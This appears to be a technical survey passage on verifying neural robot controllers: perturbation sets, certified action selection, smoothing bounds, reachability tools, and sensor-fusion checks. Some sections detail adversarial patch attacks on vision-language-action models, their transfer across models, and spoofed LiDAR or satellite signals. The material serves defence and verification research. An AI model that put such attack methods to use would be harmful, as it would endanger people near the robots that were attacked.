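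An engineer could narrow the gap by combining surrogates with error sets. The network's output for real images taken in known states will differ somewhat from its output for generated images of the same states. Conformal prediction can turn the recorded differences into a limit, which the verifier adds to the surrogate's output as an additional error. The surrogate would account for the predictable effects of position and light, and the error set for the rest. The combined guarantee would be statistical and would again require future images to resemble the recorded ones. Geng and colleagues measured the differences in commands for simulated cameras, but they report averages, whereas verification requires a limit on the largest difference.

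## Adversarial perturbation by small changes, patches and false signals

An attacker can choose an error that appears in no recording, so the engineer cannot use recordings to set limits on the error. The engineer has to define the input set by deciding what the attacker could change, by how much and when.

| What the attacker changes | Limit on the change | When | Resulting set |
|---|---|---|---|
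| Every input | r per input | anew at every step | one box per step |
| Every input | τ for the whole run | whenever he likes | one ball for the whole run |
| One patch of the image | none inside the patch | at every step | one box for each position of the patch |
| Up to k readings | none for those k readings | at every step | one box for each choice of k readings |

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses the second model, in which the squares of all the changes in a run add up to at most τ². If τ is 1 and the robot takes one reading in each of 100 steps, the attacker can shift a single reading by 1 or all 100 by 0.1. A box with a limit of 0.1 per reading permits the second attack but not the first.

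None of these sets depends on what the attacker knows, so a sound bound holds whether the attacker has a copy of the network or knows nothing about it.

### Worst-case and random errors

A sound bound holds for every error in the set, regardless of its source. The robot on the track ends its first step between 0.415 and 0.585 whether noise or an attacker shifts the reading by up to 0.05. Everett and colleagues therefore use one ball for both noise and attacks in their collision-avoidance work. The attacker can move the reading away from the true state only as far as the ball's radii allow, so the robot can construct a ball of the same size around the reading that must contain the true state.

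Random testing gives no such protection. Consider a response that is simply the average of 3,072 inputs, the number of values in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, and suppose that each input may be off by up to r. If every input is r too high, the average is also r too high. Independent random errors, spread evenly between −r and r, mostly cancel out. Each has a standard deviation of r/√3, so their average has a standard deviation of

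r / √(3 × 3,072) = r / 96.

The worst error in the box shifts the output by 96 of these standard deviations. A random test has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of producing even a tenth of that shift, so no practical number of random tests would produce a shift close to the worst one.

For n equally weighted inputs the ratio is √(3n), and smaller if a few inputs carry most of the weight. With two inputs it is only 2.4, so tests with random noise are much less misleading for a robot that reads a few numbers than for one with a camera. But random errors also cancel over time, while an attacker can push in the same direction at every step. Everett and colleagues tested a network that balances a pole on a cart from four measurements and earns one point per step, up to 200. Uniform noise of up to 0.5 in each measurement reduced its average score from 200 to 145. An attack limited to 0.075, less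 than a sixth as much, reduced it to 105.

### Choosing the action with the best lower bound

A verifier can show that an attack might change a robot's decision, but the robot must still act. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) proposed CARRL, which uses the verifier's bounds to choose the action. Everett and colleagues completed a longer version in 2021, adding a certificate and further tests.

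CARRL works with a deep Q-network, which estimates the total reward, or value, the robot will collect if it takes each available action now. An ordinary controller takes the action with the highest value. CARRL places a ball around the observation and uses linear relaxation of the ReLUs to find a lower bound on each action's value over that ball. The robot then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

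Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.25 for a collision, as in the collision-avoidance simulation. At the observed position of an obstacle, the network gives a value of 0.9 to driving straight and 0.7 to turning. Over all the positions in the ball, the value of driving straight is bounded between −0.2 and 0.95, and that of turning between 0.5 and 0.75. An ordinary controller drives straight because that has the higher value at the observed position, while CARRL turns because turning has the higher lower bound.

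The certificate limits how much the robot can lose by not knowing the true state. No action can have a value above 0.95, the highest upper bound, and turning has a value of at least 0.5, so turning is at most 0.45 worse than the best action for the true state. These values are the network's estimates. Everett and colleagues assume that training, which used correct observations, made them correct. If the network overrates an action, the robot can still collide even though the certificate is valid, so the certificate is a weaker guarantee than a reachable set that avoids the obstacle.

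In the simulation, the robot moves at 1 metre per second and chooses among 11 headings while another agent crosses its path. Errors affect only the other agent's measured position. Larger radii reduced collisions under both noise and attack. They also raised the reward up to a radius of about 0.1 metres, but the reward fell sharply beyond about 0.2 metres. At a radius of 2 metres, the robot moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

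Everett and colleagues attribute part of this to the training data. Very cautious actions take the robot into situations it rarely met in training, where its values are unreliable. Lütjens and colleagues add that correct values would not fully solve the problem. If the ball is so large that every action might end in a collision, the robot may stop or flee whatever the network has learned.

In the cart-pole task, CARRL with a radius of 0.1 restored the score under attack from 105 to the full 200. The attack was smaller than the radius, so the certificate applied. In the 2019 version, uniform noise of up to 0.25 reduced another network's score from 199 to 141, and CARRL with a radius of 0.05 raised it to 180. Many of those errors were larger than the radius, so the improvement was measured in tests but not guaranteed.

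The best radius was close to the attacker's limit when the robot faced an attack, but smaller than the noise limit when it faced noise. Everett and colleagues attribute this to attacks lying on the edge of the ball, while random errors mostly lie inside it. A guarantee against noise needs the full radius, even though a smaller one gives a better average score.

CARRL's bounds need little computation. On a desktop processor, they increased the time for each collision-avoidance decision from 0.3 to about 1.9 milliseconds. For radii below 0.1, a slower method with tighter bounds chose the same action as CARRL more than 99 per cent of the time. Looser bounds don't change the chosen action if the ranking of the actions stays the same.

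In the video game Pong, Everett and colleagues consider an attacker who moves the ball on the screen down by up to seven pixels. This suits images better than allowing any change within a fixed distance in pixel values. The program runs the network on an image for each of the eight possible heights and takes the action whose lowest value across those images is highest. The calculation is exact because the attacker changes only the ball's height, so the program can check every case.

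### Lower bounds on the reward of a whole run

CARRL certifies one decision at a time, while *CAMP in the Odyssey* and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) bound the reward of a whole run. Both papers use smoothing, deliberately adding Gaussian noise to the observations.

Suppose the added noise has a standard deviation of σ and the attacker shifts the first observation by a distance of ε. The network then receives an observation from a bell curve whose centre has moved by ε. The old and new curves largely overlap if ε is small, so the probability of any outcome changes by at most

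2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. For ε = σ/2, this is just under 0.2. If the controller keeps the pole upright in 95 per cent of runs with the added noise, it does so in at least 75 per cent of runs under attack. The argument needs no bounds on the network itself, so it applies to a network of any size that still works with noisy inputs.

Li and colleagues also assume that the attack hits only the first observation, reasoning that its effects carry through the rest of the run. They bound a quantity that penalises variable results, roughly the average reward minus a multiple of the reward's variance. In simulations of a lunar lander, the pole on a cart and a machine-replacement problem, training the controller to avoid risk generally raised the certified bound, especially against larger attacks, but too much caution lowered it again.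 They describe this as the first effort to improve such certificates as well as compute them, although *CAMP in the Odyssey* had a similar aim the year before.

A lower bound on average reward does not rule out a crash in a particular run. Li and colleagues also estimate their bound from simulated runs, so it holds with 99 per cent confidence. Their method doesn't cover boxes, where each input can change by up to r, and enclosing a box in a Euclidean ball works badly for images. With 3,072 inputs, the corners of the box are √3,072 × r, or about 55r, from its centre. The controller would have to work with enough added noise to mask shifts of that length.

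### A patch as a union of boxes

Making a small change to every pixel usually requires access to the data between the camera and the network, whereas a printed patch only has to be in the camera's view. The patch changes few pixels, but it can change them completely. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) models an attacker who chooses one region from a permitted set and fills it with any content.

A square patch of 8 by 8 pixels in a 32-by-32 colour image can start in any of 25 rows and 25 columns, which gives 625 positions. In each position, the 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 values under the patch can vary over their whole range, and the other 2,880 stay unchanged. Each position therefore defines a box of possible inputs, and the input set is the union of these 625 boxes.

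The smallest single box around the union is useless because every pixel lies under the patch in at least one position, so all 3,072 values are free and the box contains every possible image. A verifier has to bound the network's outputs for each position separately, and these proofs establish the property only if all 625 succeed. Each proof is also hard, because pixel values that range from black to white leave the signs of many ReLU inputs uncertain.

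The union of boxes does not restrict what the patch looks like, so it already contains patches that resemble ordinary pictures, which a person might overlook. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested such patches on a simulated robot, and on average 79 to 100 per cent of its runs failed, depending on the setting.

PatchCleanser defends image classifiers against patches without bounding the network's outputs. It applies a set of masks to the image, chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. In the small image, nine masks of 16 by 16 pixels are enough if they start at rows and columns 0, 9 and 16. If the network labels the unattacked image correctly under each mask and each pair of masks, no 8-by-8 patch can change the defended answer, because one of the masks hides the patch and the network is known to be right with that mask in place. Checking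 the nine single masks and 36 pairs takes 45 ordinary evaluations of the network.

The network must recognise objects that the masks partly hide. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) measures the effect of training networks to do this, for patches that cover 2.4 per cent of the image. With normally trained networks, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7 and 4.8 per cent of the test images. Mask-aware training raised these figures to 53.5 and 60.0 per cent, and reduced accuracy on unattacked images by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

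The better of the two networks classified 85.7 per cent of the images correctly against the adversarial patches in the test, all of which were digital. The defence guarantees 60.0 per cent accuracy against every patch. Each image needed 666 evaluations, which corresponds to 36 masks and their 630 pairs.

### Patches against vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the drawer", directly into robot movements. OpenVLA, a widely tested example, has seven billion parameters.

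In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) placed a printed patch, 18 centimetres square, in the workspace of a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, without changing the model or its instructions. They ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. The patch reduced the success rate from 72 to 12 per cent for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58 to 8 per cent for moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another.

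These trials compare the patch with an empty space, so part of the drop may come from having any unfamiliar picture in view. Simulations that include a random patch can separate this effect from that of the adversarial design. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same adversarial patch on five robot models, with 400 runs per model and condition. The patch was designed using only the first model, FastWAM. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

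| Model | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5 | 62.25 | 35.25 |
| LaWAM | 99 | 92.25 | 41.75 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86 | 41.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.5 | 49.25 |
| π0 | 93 | 76.25 | 24.25 |

A random patch substantially harms some of the models, especially FastWAM, but the adversarial patch harms all of them much more. Random patches barely affect LaWAM, so an engineer who tested it only with those would underestimate the harm an adversarial patch can do.

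The patch's position also made a large difference. At three other places on the table, the same patch left success rates between 50 and 91 per cent. Testing only a few positions can therefore miss the dangerous ones, so the set has to include every position.

Keeping a model's design secret is not a reliable defence either, because the patch worked on four models that Liu and colleagues had not used to create it.

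### Defences and the one certificate that reaches these models

Simple image processing barely helped in Wang and colleagues' simulations. On average, 81 per cent of attacked runs failed without processing, compared with 79 per cent after JPEG compression and 80 per cent after blurring.

Retraining the part of OpenVLA that processes images worked much better. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, using the original model's behaviour on clean images as a guide so that the retrained model bases its actions on the same parts of the scene even when a patch is in view. In simulation, the original model failed in every attacked run, while the retrained one failed in 28.6 per cent of them. Without a patch, the failure rates were almost the same, at 23.2 and 23.5 per cent. The retrained model needs no extra computation on the robot.

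On a real arm, the patch reduced the original model's average success over three tasks from 72 to 23 per cent, while the retrained model achieved 65 per cent with the patch present. Zhang and colleagues adapted the patch to the retrained model in the simulations, but on the arm they used the same printed patch for both models. The arm result is therefore weaker evidence that retraining protects against an attacker who knows of the defence.

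Defences often fail against attacks adapted to them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that such attacks substantially bypass existing defences for networks that locate objects in images, although a few defences held up relatively well. Retraining a network does not bound the effect of patches that nobody has tried.

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers a certificate against adversarial patches for vision-language-action models. It adapts PatchCleanser's masking from labels to movements, which are harder to compare because two masked images rarely lead to exactly the same movement. At each decision, the program applies one mask to the image and computes an action. It then adds each possible second mask in turn and computes the action again. If all the new actions are close enough to the first, the robot carries out the first action. Otherwise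 the program tries another first mask. One of the second masks must have covered the patch, so the robot's action is close to one that the model computed without seeing the patch.

Lu and colleagues apply conformal prediction to unattacked runs to set the tolerance for what counts as close enough. They choose a tolerance at which at least half of new unattacked runs should pass the test at every decision. For more runs to pass, the tolerance would have to be wider, and the certificate would then permit larger deviations.

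The certificate doesn't guarantee that the robot completes its task. The masks hide part of the scene, so the action that the model computes without seeing the patch may be wrong. Lu and colleagues can guarantee success only if every run made up of such actions succeeds. Their experiments with masked images make this condition plausible for many tasks but don't prove it.

In simulated patch attacks on four models, 84 to 94 per cent of defended runs succeeded on average, and 62 to 94 per cent succeeded and passed the test at every decision. On a real arm, the robot succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch, four with the patch, and six with the patch and the defence. Three of those six passed the test at every decision. With only ten trials per condition, the improvement from four to six could easily be due to chance.

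The percentages for certified runs also mean something different from those for traffic signs. A certified traffic sign is safe from every patch up to the given size, whereas CertVLA tests each action during the run, with the actual patch in view. Another patch might make more actions fail. When an action fails, the robot falls back on one without a guarantee. An engineer could make the robot stop instead, but an attacker could then halt it at will.

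The size limit applies to the patch as it appears in the image, so whether a patch is within the limit depends on its distance from the camera. Suppose a patch 18 centimetres wide appears 36 pixels wide at a distance of 1 metre. At half a metre, it appears 72 pixels wide, and a certificate for patches of up to 38 pixels, one of the sizes Lu and colleagues tested, would no longer cover it. This is a particular problem for a wrist camera, which moves towards the objects the robot handles.

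The method treats the model as a black box and runs it many times. With 64 masks, as in one tested setting, each certified action takes at least 64 runs. Methods that propagate a set of possible inputs through the network are much further from handling models of this size. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had about one-fiftieth as many parameters as OpenVLA.

### False signals and agreement among sensors

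Attacks can also target inputs other than camera images. Lütjens and colleagues mention LiDAR points and the estimated positions of pedestrians, and note that robots may send their readings over insecure messaging software. A false signal can make a LiDAR report an obstacle that doesn't exist, or a satellite receiver report a position on the wrong street.

A norm ball is a poor model of such an attack because a false reading can be far from the true one. A false LiDAR point can lie anywhere within the sensor's range, and a false satellite position can be anywhere on Earth. An engineer can sometimes justify a limit on how many readings are false, but not on how far each one is from the true value. The input set is then a union of boxes again, with one box for each set of readings that the attacker might control. If up to two of ten readings may be false, the union has 45 boxes, one for each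 pair, and both readings in the pair can take any value.

How much false readings can change the result depends on how the robot combines its readings. Suppose 1,000 laser points fall on a wall, and each measured distance is correct to within 3 centimetres. An attacker controls 20 of the points and can move each by up to 100 metres. If the robot averages the distances, the attacker can shift the result by up to 2 metres. If it takes the median, the middle value after sorting, the result stays within 3 centimetres of the true distance as long as fewer than half of the points are false.

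The limit has to apply to each object separately, because a distant pedestrian may return only 20 points in a scan. An attacker who controls 20 points could falsify all of them, even though they are a tiny share of the scan's points.

The same reasoning gives the number of readings that a robot needs. Leaving noise aside, suppose that d correct readings are enough to determine the unknown quantities, and that at most k of n readings are false. The robot looks for an answer that fits at least n − k of the readings. No more than k of those can be false, so at least n − 2k correct readings fit the answer too. If n − 2k is at least d, only the true answer is possible. The robot therefore needs

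n ≥ d + 2k

readings. A satellite receiver has four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its clock, so it needs six satellites to find the correct position despite one false signal. With five, it can generally notice that something is wrong but cannot tell which signal to discard.

This count assumes that the attacker controls only a few of the signals. If one source imitates all the satellites, the readings may all be false and still agree perfectly. The whole receiver then counts as one sensor, and the robot has to compare it with sensors that work differently.

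When sensors are noisy, their agreement gives a range instead of an exact position. Suppose three independent sensors measure the same position, each correct to within 0.5 metres, and at most one is false. The true position lies in at least two of the three intervals. If the correct sensors read 10.2 and 10.6 metres and the false one reads 25, only positions between 10.1 and 10.7 lie in two intervals. A false reading of 11.0 does more harm, because it extends the range to 11.1. No false reading can extend the range beyond the intervals of the correct sensors, so every position in it is within 1 metre of the true position.

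Two sensors give less protection. Suppose that after 100 metres of driving, a robot's wheel encoders are off by at most 2 metres and a genuine satellite position is off by at most 3 metres. The two estimates should differ by no more than 5 metres. A false satellite position that passes this check can be up to 7 metres from the true position, because it can be 5 metres from the encoders' estimate, which can itself be off by 2 metres. The check therefore limits the error an attacker can cause, provided that the attacker cannot also tamper with the encoders.

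The robot must not treat the satellite position as accurate to within 3 metres just because it passed the check. If the robot restarts the encoder estimate from that position every 100 metres and treats the starting point as exact, each check allows another 7 metres of error. After ten checks, the robot could be 70 metres from its estimated position even though every check passed.

An engineer with two obstacle sensors has to choose which failure to accept if one of them receives false signals. If the robot brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, the false signals cannot hide an obstacle that the other sensor detects, but they can stop the robot on an empty road. If the robot brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, the false signals alone cannot cause needless braking, but they can hide a real obstacle and cause a collision. A majority vote among three sensors prevents both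 failures when only one receives false signals, as long as the other two detect every real obstacle and raise no false alarms.

Comparing sensors also helps only with quantities that more than one sensor measures. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) bases a defence on consistency between camera images and the robot's measurements of its posture. An arm's joint sensors can reveal an error in the camera's estimate of the gripper's position. They don't measure where the bottle is, so an attack that affects only the bottle's apparent position would not create a disagreement between the camera and the joint sensors.

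## Unknown initial conditions

The effect of an uncertain start can fade, as it did for the robot on the track. But a robot can hit something before then. And if its network steers left from one start and right from another, a tiny difference between starts can decide the whole route. A proof also doesn't cover a robot that starts outside the initial set, so an engineer has to choose the set and make sure the robot starts in it.

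### What is unknown at the start

The most obvious unknowns are the robot's speed and its pose, meaning its position and orientation. A worker may put a robot down a few centimetres off its mark, or a drone's network may take over from a pilot mid-flight.

If the network reacts to other objects, the initial set should also include their positions and speeds. In a cruise-control benchmark that Akinwande and colleagues used, the state consists of the position, speed and acceleration of each of two cars. The lead car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road, at 32.0 to 32.2 metres per second. The car that the network controls starts between 10 and 11 metres along the road, at 30.0 to 30.2 metres per second.

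Some networks also have a memory, a list of numbers h that they update each cycle by h(t+1) = g(h(t), y(t)). Their commands depend on h, so h(0) is part of the initial state. Software often sets h(0) to zero when the robot is switched on. This value is known exactly, but it can still cause errors. Suppose a network stores the last measured position and calculates speed from the change in position. If the stored position starts at zero and the robot is standing still at 1 metre, then at ten readings a second the network's first calculated speed is 10 metres per second.

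If the analysis begins in the middle of a run, the network's memory may hold any values that earlier readings could have produced. Many networks with memory compute each stored number with the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1, so a box with those limits contains every possible memory state. But a memory of 64 numbers adds 64 uncertain coordinates. Resetting the memory when the network takes over removes this uncertainty.

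### Permitted starts and possible starts

Before deployment, the initial set contains every starting state that the designer wants to permit. It should be large, because the robot may only operate from starting states that the proof covers. Once the robot is switched on, it computes a second, much smaller initial set that contains only the states consistent with its first sensor measurements.

If the sensors measure the whole state with an additive error, the first measurement is y(0) = x(0) + v(0), where v(0) lies in the set of permitted sensor errors V. The initial state x(0) = y(0) − v(0) therefore lies in the set y(0) ⊕ (−V), which equals y(0) ⊕ V when V is symmetric about the origin.

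Robbins and colleagues used this formula in the real-robot experiment mentioned in the section on sensor noise. A person drove a small wheeled robot around a laboratory by remote control while overhead cameras tracked its position accurately. The researchers added noise to the position data to imitate a satellite receiver, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres and a cut-off at 0.6 metres. The wheel encoders gave the speed to within 0.25 metres per second, and the inertial unit gave the heading to within 0.262 radians (15 degrees).

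The heading error matters because the program uses velocity along the room's axes, while the encoders measure it along the robot's. At 1 metre per second, a heading error of 15 degrees can leave a sideways velocity of up to 0.26 metres per second undetected. The program therefore enlarges the velocity part of the initial set to include this error. The position part is an octagon around the first measured position. The published formula gives it a radius of about 0.3 metres, which is probably a misprint, since the measurements had a root-mean-square error of 0.31 metres and the cut-off was 0.6 metres.

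Starting from this initial set, a set-membership filter updated the set of possible states ten times a second. The true position was inside the set at all 400 steps. An update took about 9 milliseconds on the robot's Raspberry Pi. Every tenth update also replaced an old set with a box to keep the description short, which took another 50 milliseconds. Both fit within the 100 milliseconds between updates.

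The first measurements narrow the ranges only for the coordinates that the sensors measure. For the cart with a laser that measures distance, the first reading narrows the range of possible positions, but the speed could still be anywhere in its permitted range until a second reading narrows it.

No neural network controlled the robot in this experiment, but a verifier could start from a set computed in the same way. Everett and colleagues suggest another use, which is to check before the robot starts that its state belongs to a set from which a proof guarantees success. If measurements are uncertain, every possible starting state must be in that set, which can be hard to achieve. In a standard benchmark called Unicycle, a simplified car starts in a square 5 centimetres wide, with its heading known to within about half a degree. A robot whose position sensor can be off by 0.6 metres could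 not confirm from its first reading that it was in that square.

### Why large initial sets give loose bounds

A larger initial set makes the straight lines around each ReLU less accurate. Suppose a ReLU's input is centred on 1. If it varies by up to 1 in either direction, it is never negative, and the program can represent the ReLU exactly. If it varies by up to 3, it lies between −2 and 4, and the parallel lines around the ReLU are 4 × 2/6, or about 1.33, apart vertically. A larger set also leaves more ReLUs with inputs that could be either negative or positive.

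The looseness compounds because each step starts from the overestimated set the last one produced. Suppose the robot on the track may start anywhere between −1 and 1, without noise, and the network halves its distance from the mark at every step. Because both ReLUs may have inputs of either sign, the program can prove with parallel lines only that the distance shrinks to three quarters of its previous value at each step. After five steps the robot is within 0.031 of the mark, but the bound is 0.237, which is 7.6 times too wide. After ten steps the bound is 58 times too wide.

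### Splitting the initial set into cells

The usual remedy is to split the initial set into smaller cells, compute the reachable sets for each cell, and take their union. Every possible initial state belongs to at least one cell, so the union is still sound.

Where the initial set is cut can matter more than how many cuts are made. On the track, cutting the set in half at zero makes the bounds exact. Cutting it into three equal cells is worse because the middle cell still contains positions on both sides of zero. After five steps, the bound for that cell is 0.079, about 2.5 times too wide.

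Everett and colleagues adapted a method that uses simulations to decide where to split the set of possible initial states, instead of dividing it into a uniform grid. The program simulates a sample of initial states and draws a box around the simulated states at each step. It then bounds the states reachable from the whole initial set, cuts the set in half, and keeps halving the cell whose bound extends furthest beyond the box. Cells whose bounds stay inside the box need no further cuts. The simulations only determine where to cut, so the bounds stay sound even if the sample missed the worst initial state.

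Even a uniform grid can greatly reduce the error. In the 2021 test of Reach-LP on the cart, which control engineers call a double integrator, a grid of 16 cells increased the computing time about 15-fold but reduced the error 47-fold, from 1,590 to 34. With an error of 34, the computed set still has 35 times the area of the box around the simulated carts, so it is about six times as wide in each direction.

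This works well for two coordinates. Dividing each coordinate into ten parts makes 100 cells in two dimensions, but a million in six. Reach-LP took 0.11 seconds for a single cell of the six-coordinate drone, so a million cells would take about 30 hours on the same processor. With 12 coordinates and the same time per cell, the calculation would take about 3,500 years. Sharing the cells among several processors would help little at that scale, so a program has to divide only the coordinates that matter.

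### Branch and bound in 2026

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande and colleagues, September 2026) presents CLIPPER, a verifier that automatically chooses how to cut the set of possible states into pieces. It uses the gradient of the current bound to estimate how much each possible cut would help, then makes the most promising one. It can cut the initial set or the set of states at a later step. In two tests with 96 pieces each, allowing later cuts reduced the volume of the final set by factors of 1.4 and 1.7 compared with cutting only the initial set, but the calculation took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

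The property is true in eight of the 12 standard problems mentioned earlier. It is false in the other four, so the tools could only compute reachable sets for those. The table shows how long CLIPPER and CORA took to prove the eight true properties.

| Task | State coordinates | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Cart stabilised by a rotating arm | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
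| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | no proof |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Navigation, robustly trained network | 4 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Navigation, ordinary network | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof |
| Drone | 12 | 50 | no proof | no proof |

The number of coordinates is a poor predictor of how long a proof takes. CLIPPER proved a property of six coordinates in half a second but failed on the docking task, which has four. The docking spacecraft may start anywhere in a square 36 metres wide, and the drone's start varies in six coordinates, so large initial sets may partly explain these failures. They can't fully explain them, because one car's starting position in the cruise-control problem can also vary by 20 metres.

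The two navigation problems have the same start, obstacle and goal, and differ only in the network. CLIPPER took an eighth as long on the network trained to withstand adversarial perturbation as on the other. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on both problems and on Unicycle, probably because CLIPPER stores boxes and suffers from the wrapping effect when the robot turns.

Akinwande and colleagues also tried CLIPPER on the 3,868 starting cells of the camera-braking benchmark that Cai and colleagues had left unresolved, and it proved 1,116 of them safe. For 1,105 of those, a simple calculation was enough without analyzing the network, because drag alone would stop the car in time even if the network never braked.

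### Working backwards from the target

Splitting the initial set into smaller parts can fail when the network may steer the robot along either of two routes. Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, simulated a ground robot whose network steers it around one side of an obstacle or the other, depending on where it starts. If the initial set includes starts that lead to each route, a single box around the later positions also contains the obstacle between them, so the proof fails even though the robot never hits the obstacle.

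Unless a boundary between cells follows the network's dividing line exactly, at least one cell will contain initial states from both sides of it. Rober and colleagues used a 4 by 4 grid with one boundary along the scene's line of symmetry, but the proof still failed, probably because the trained network's dividing line was slightly off the line of symmetry.

Backward analysis starts from the obstacle and looks for all the states from which the network would steer into it. If none of them belongs to the initial set, the robot is safe. Rober and colleagues proved safety this way for nine steps in 2.35 seconds. Forward analysis took half a second but failed to prove it. When they trained a network to drive towards the obstacle from some directions, the backward sets overlapped the initial set, and the program correctly gave no proof of safety.

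A program cannot simply run a network in reverse, because many different inputs can give the same output. A ReLU that returns zero could have received any negative number. The weights can also lose information, as when a layer turns six numbers into three.

Rober and colleagues work backward from the target without inverting the network. Their program first uses only the motors' limits to find a box of states from which some command could reach the target in one step. It then uses CROWN to compute linear bounds on the network's commands over that box. Finally, it shrinks the box to a smaller one that still contains every state from which some command within those bounds reaches the target. The smaller box becomes the target for the step before.

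These boxes get looser with each step, just as forward ones do. A refined version requires each state to pass through all the later boxes on its way to the target. On the double integrator, this reduced the error in area from 22 to 2.7 but increased the computation time from 1.3 to 3.4 seconds.

### Ruling out a collision and guaranteeing arrival

With noise, "the states that lead to the target" can mean the states that must reach it or the states that may reach it. For the robot on the track with its original noise, the next position is half the current one, plus errors of up to 0.035 in total. If the target lies between −0.2 and 0.2, a robot at 0.3 lands between 0.115 and 0.185, so it must hit the target. A robot at 0.4 lands between 0.165 and 0.235, so it may hit or miss. The states that must reach the target lie between −0.33 and 0.33, and those that may reach it lie between −0.47 and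 0.47.

If the target is an obstacle, the engineer needs the set of states from which the robot may reach it. Any approximation must contain that whole set (an over-approximation), because leaving out a dangerous starting state could hide a collision, while including a harmless one only makes the proof harder. If the target is a goal, the engineer needs the set of states from which the robot is certain to reach it, and any approximation must lie entirely inside that set (an under-approximation). A program that rounded 0.33 up to 0.36 would wrongly include 0.35, from which the robot can land at 0.21 and miss the goal.

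*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, from March 2026, computes both kinds of set for robots with nonlinear equations of motion. For the over-approximation, the program first bounds the states that may reach the target over the robot's whole operating region. It then repeats the calculation over the smaller region it found, where its approximations are tighter. In the attitude-control benchmark, this repetition reduced the set's volume by a factor of about 200.

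For the under-approximation, the program picks a candidate box inside that region and uses forward analysis to check that every state in the box reaches the target. On attitude control, the fastest version that succeeded took about an hour and a half to do this for five steps.

FABRIC then combines the two directions by following the initial set forwards for at least three quarters of the run and working backwards from the target for the rest. The robot is certain to arrive if the last forward set lies inside the backward under-approximation for the goal. It is certain to avoid the unsafe states if no forward set touches them and the last one doesn't overlap any of the backward over-approximations.

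The table gives the times in seconds for the largest network tested in each benchmark. One forward run checks both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

| Benchmark | State coordinates | Steps | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, arrival | FABRIC, avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart stabilised by a rotating arm | 4 | 20 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
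| Attitude control | 6 | 10 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

FABRIC, which combines forward and backward analysis, proved both properties 3.7 times as fast as the forward method on Unicycle. On the easy cart problem, it was almost eight times slower. On attitude control, it saved time only if the engineer needed to prove avoidance alone.

Part of this advantage may already be out of date, because the comparison used a forward tool called OvertPoly, which CLIPPER has since overtaken. In CLIPPER's tests on a similar Unicycle problem, OvertPoly took 3,941 seconds and CLIPPER, using a graphics processor, took 79. To save time now, a backward analysis would have to be faster than CLIPPER. There is still a reason to work backwards, because faster bounds don't solve the problem of the two routes around an obstacle.

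### Tests of large robot models from changed starts

Vision-language-action models are far larger than the networks in these proofs, so engineers can only test how these models respond to a changed start. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) is a benchmark that does this with simulated tasks from an older benchmark, LIBERO, in which a robot arm handles household objects. It changes one of seven things: the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise or the layout of the objects. According to *Libra-VLA* (2026), it varies the starting pose by randomising either the arm's joint angles or the gripper's pose.

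*RoboSeed* (2026) reports results for ABot-M0, a model trained only on the original tasks. The original benchmark ran each task 50 times, while LIBERO-Plus ran each of its 10,030 variants once.

| Condition | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Original tasks | 96.75% |
| All LIBERO-Plus variants | 80.03% |
| Changed lighting | 94.92% |
| Changed background | 94.05% |
| Reworded instruction | 83.86% |
| Changed viewpoint | 65.67% |
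| Changed starting pose | 60.77% |

The last figure means that 608 of 1,550 runs failed. The changes differ in severity, so the table doesn't prove that this model is more sensitive to its starting pose than to lighting. However, *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) summarises other benchmarks as showing that such models are usually more sensitive to the viewpoint and the initial positions of the robot and objects than to lighting and background.

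Unlike failures caused by sensor noise, these occur when the model receives correct joint angles and a correct image of the arm, but in an unfamiliar combination. *LIBERO-Plus* attributes them to errors in the path and in the arm's final position. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) raises the possibility that a model chooses its actions based on the robot's starting pose rather than on the objects. Overall success rates cannot reveal this shortcut, because it works as long as every run starts from the usual pose.

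Newer models can do much better, avoiding a large drop in success when the starting pose changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports success in 98.2 per cent of runs on the original tasks and 96.2 per cent with a changed starting pose, the latter 6.5 percentage points more than the best competitor.

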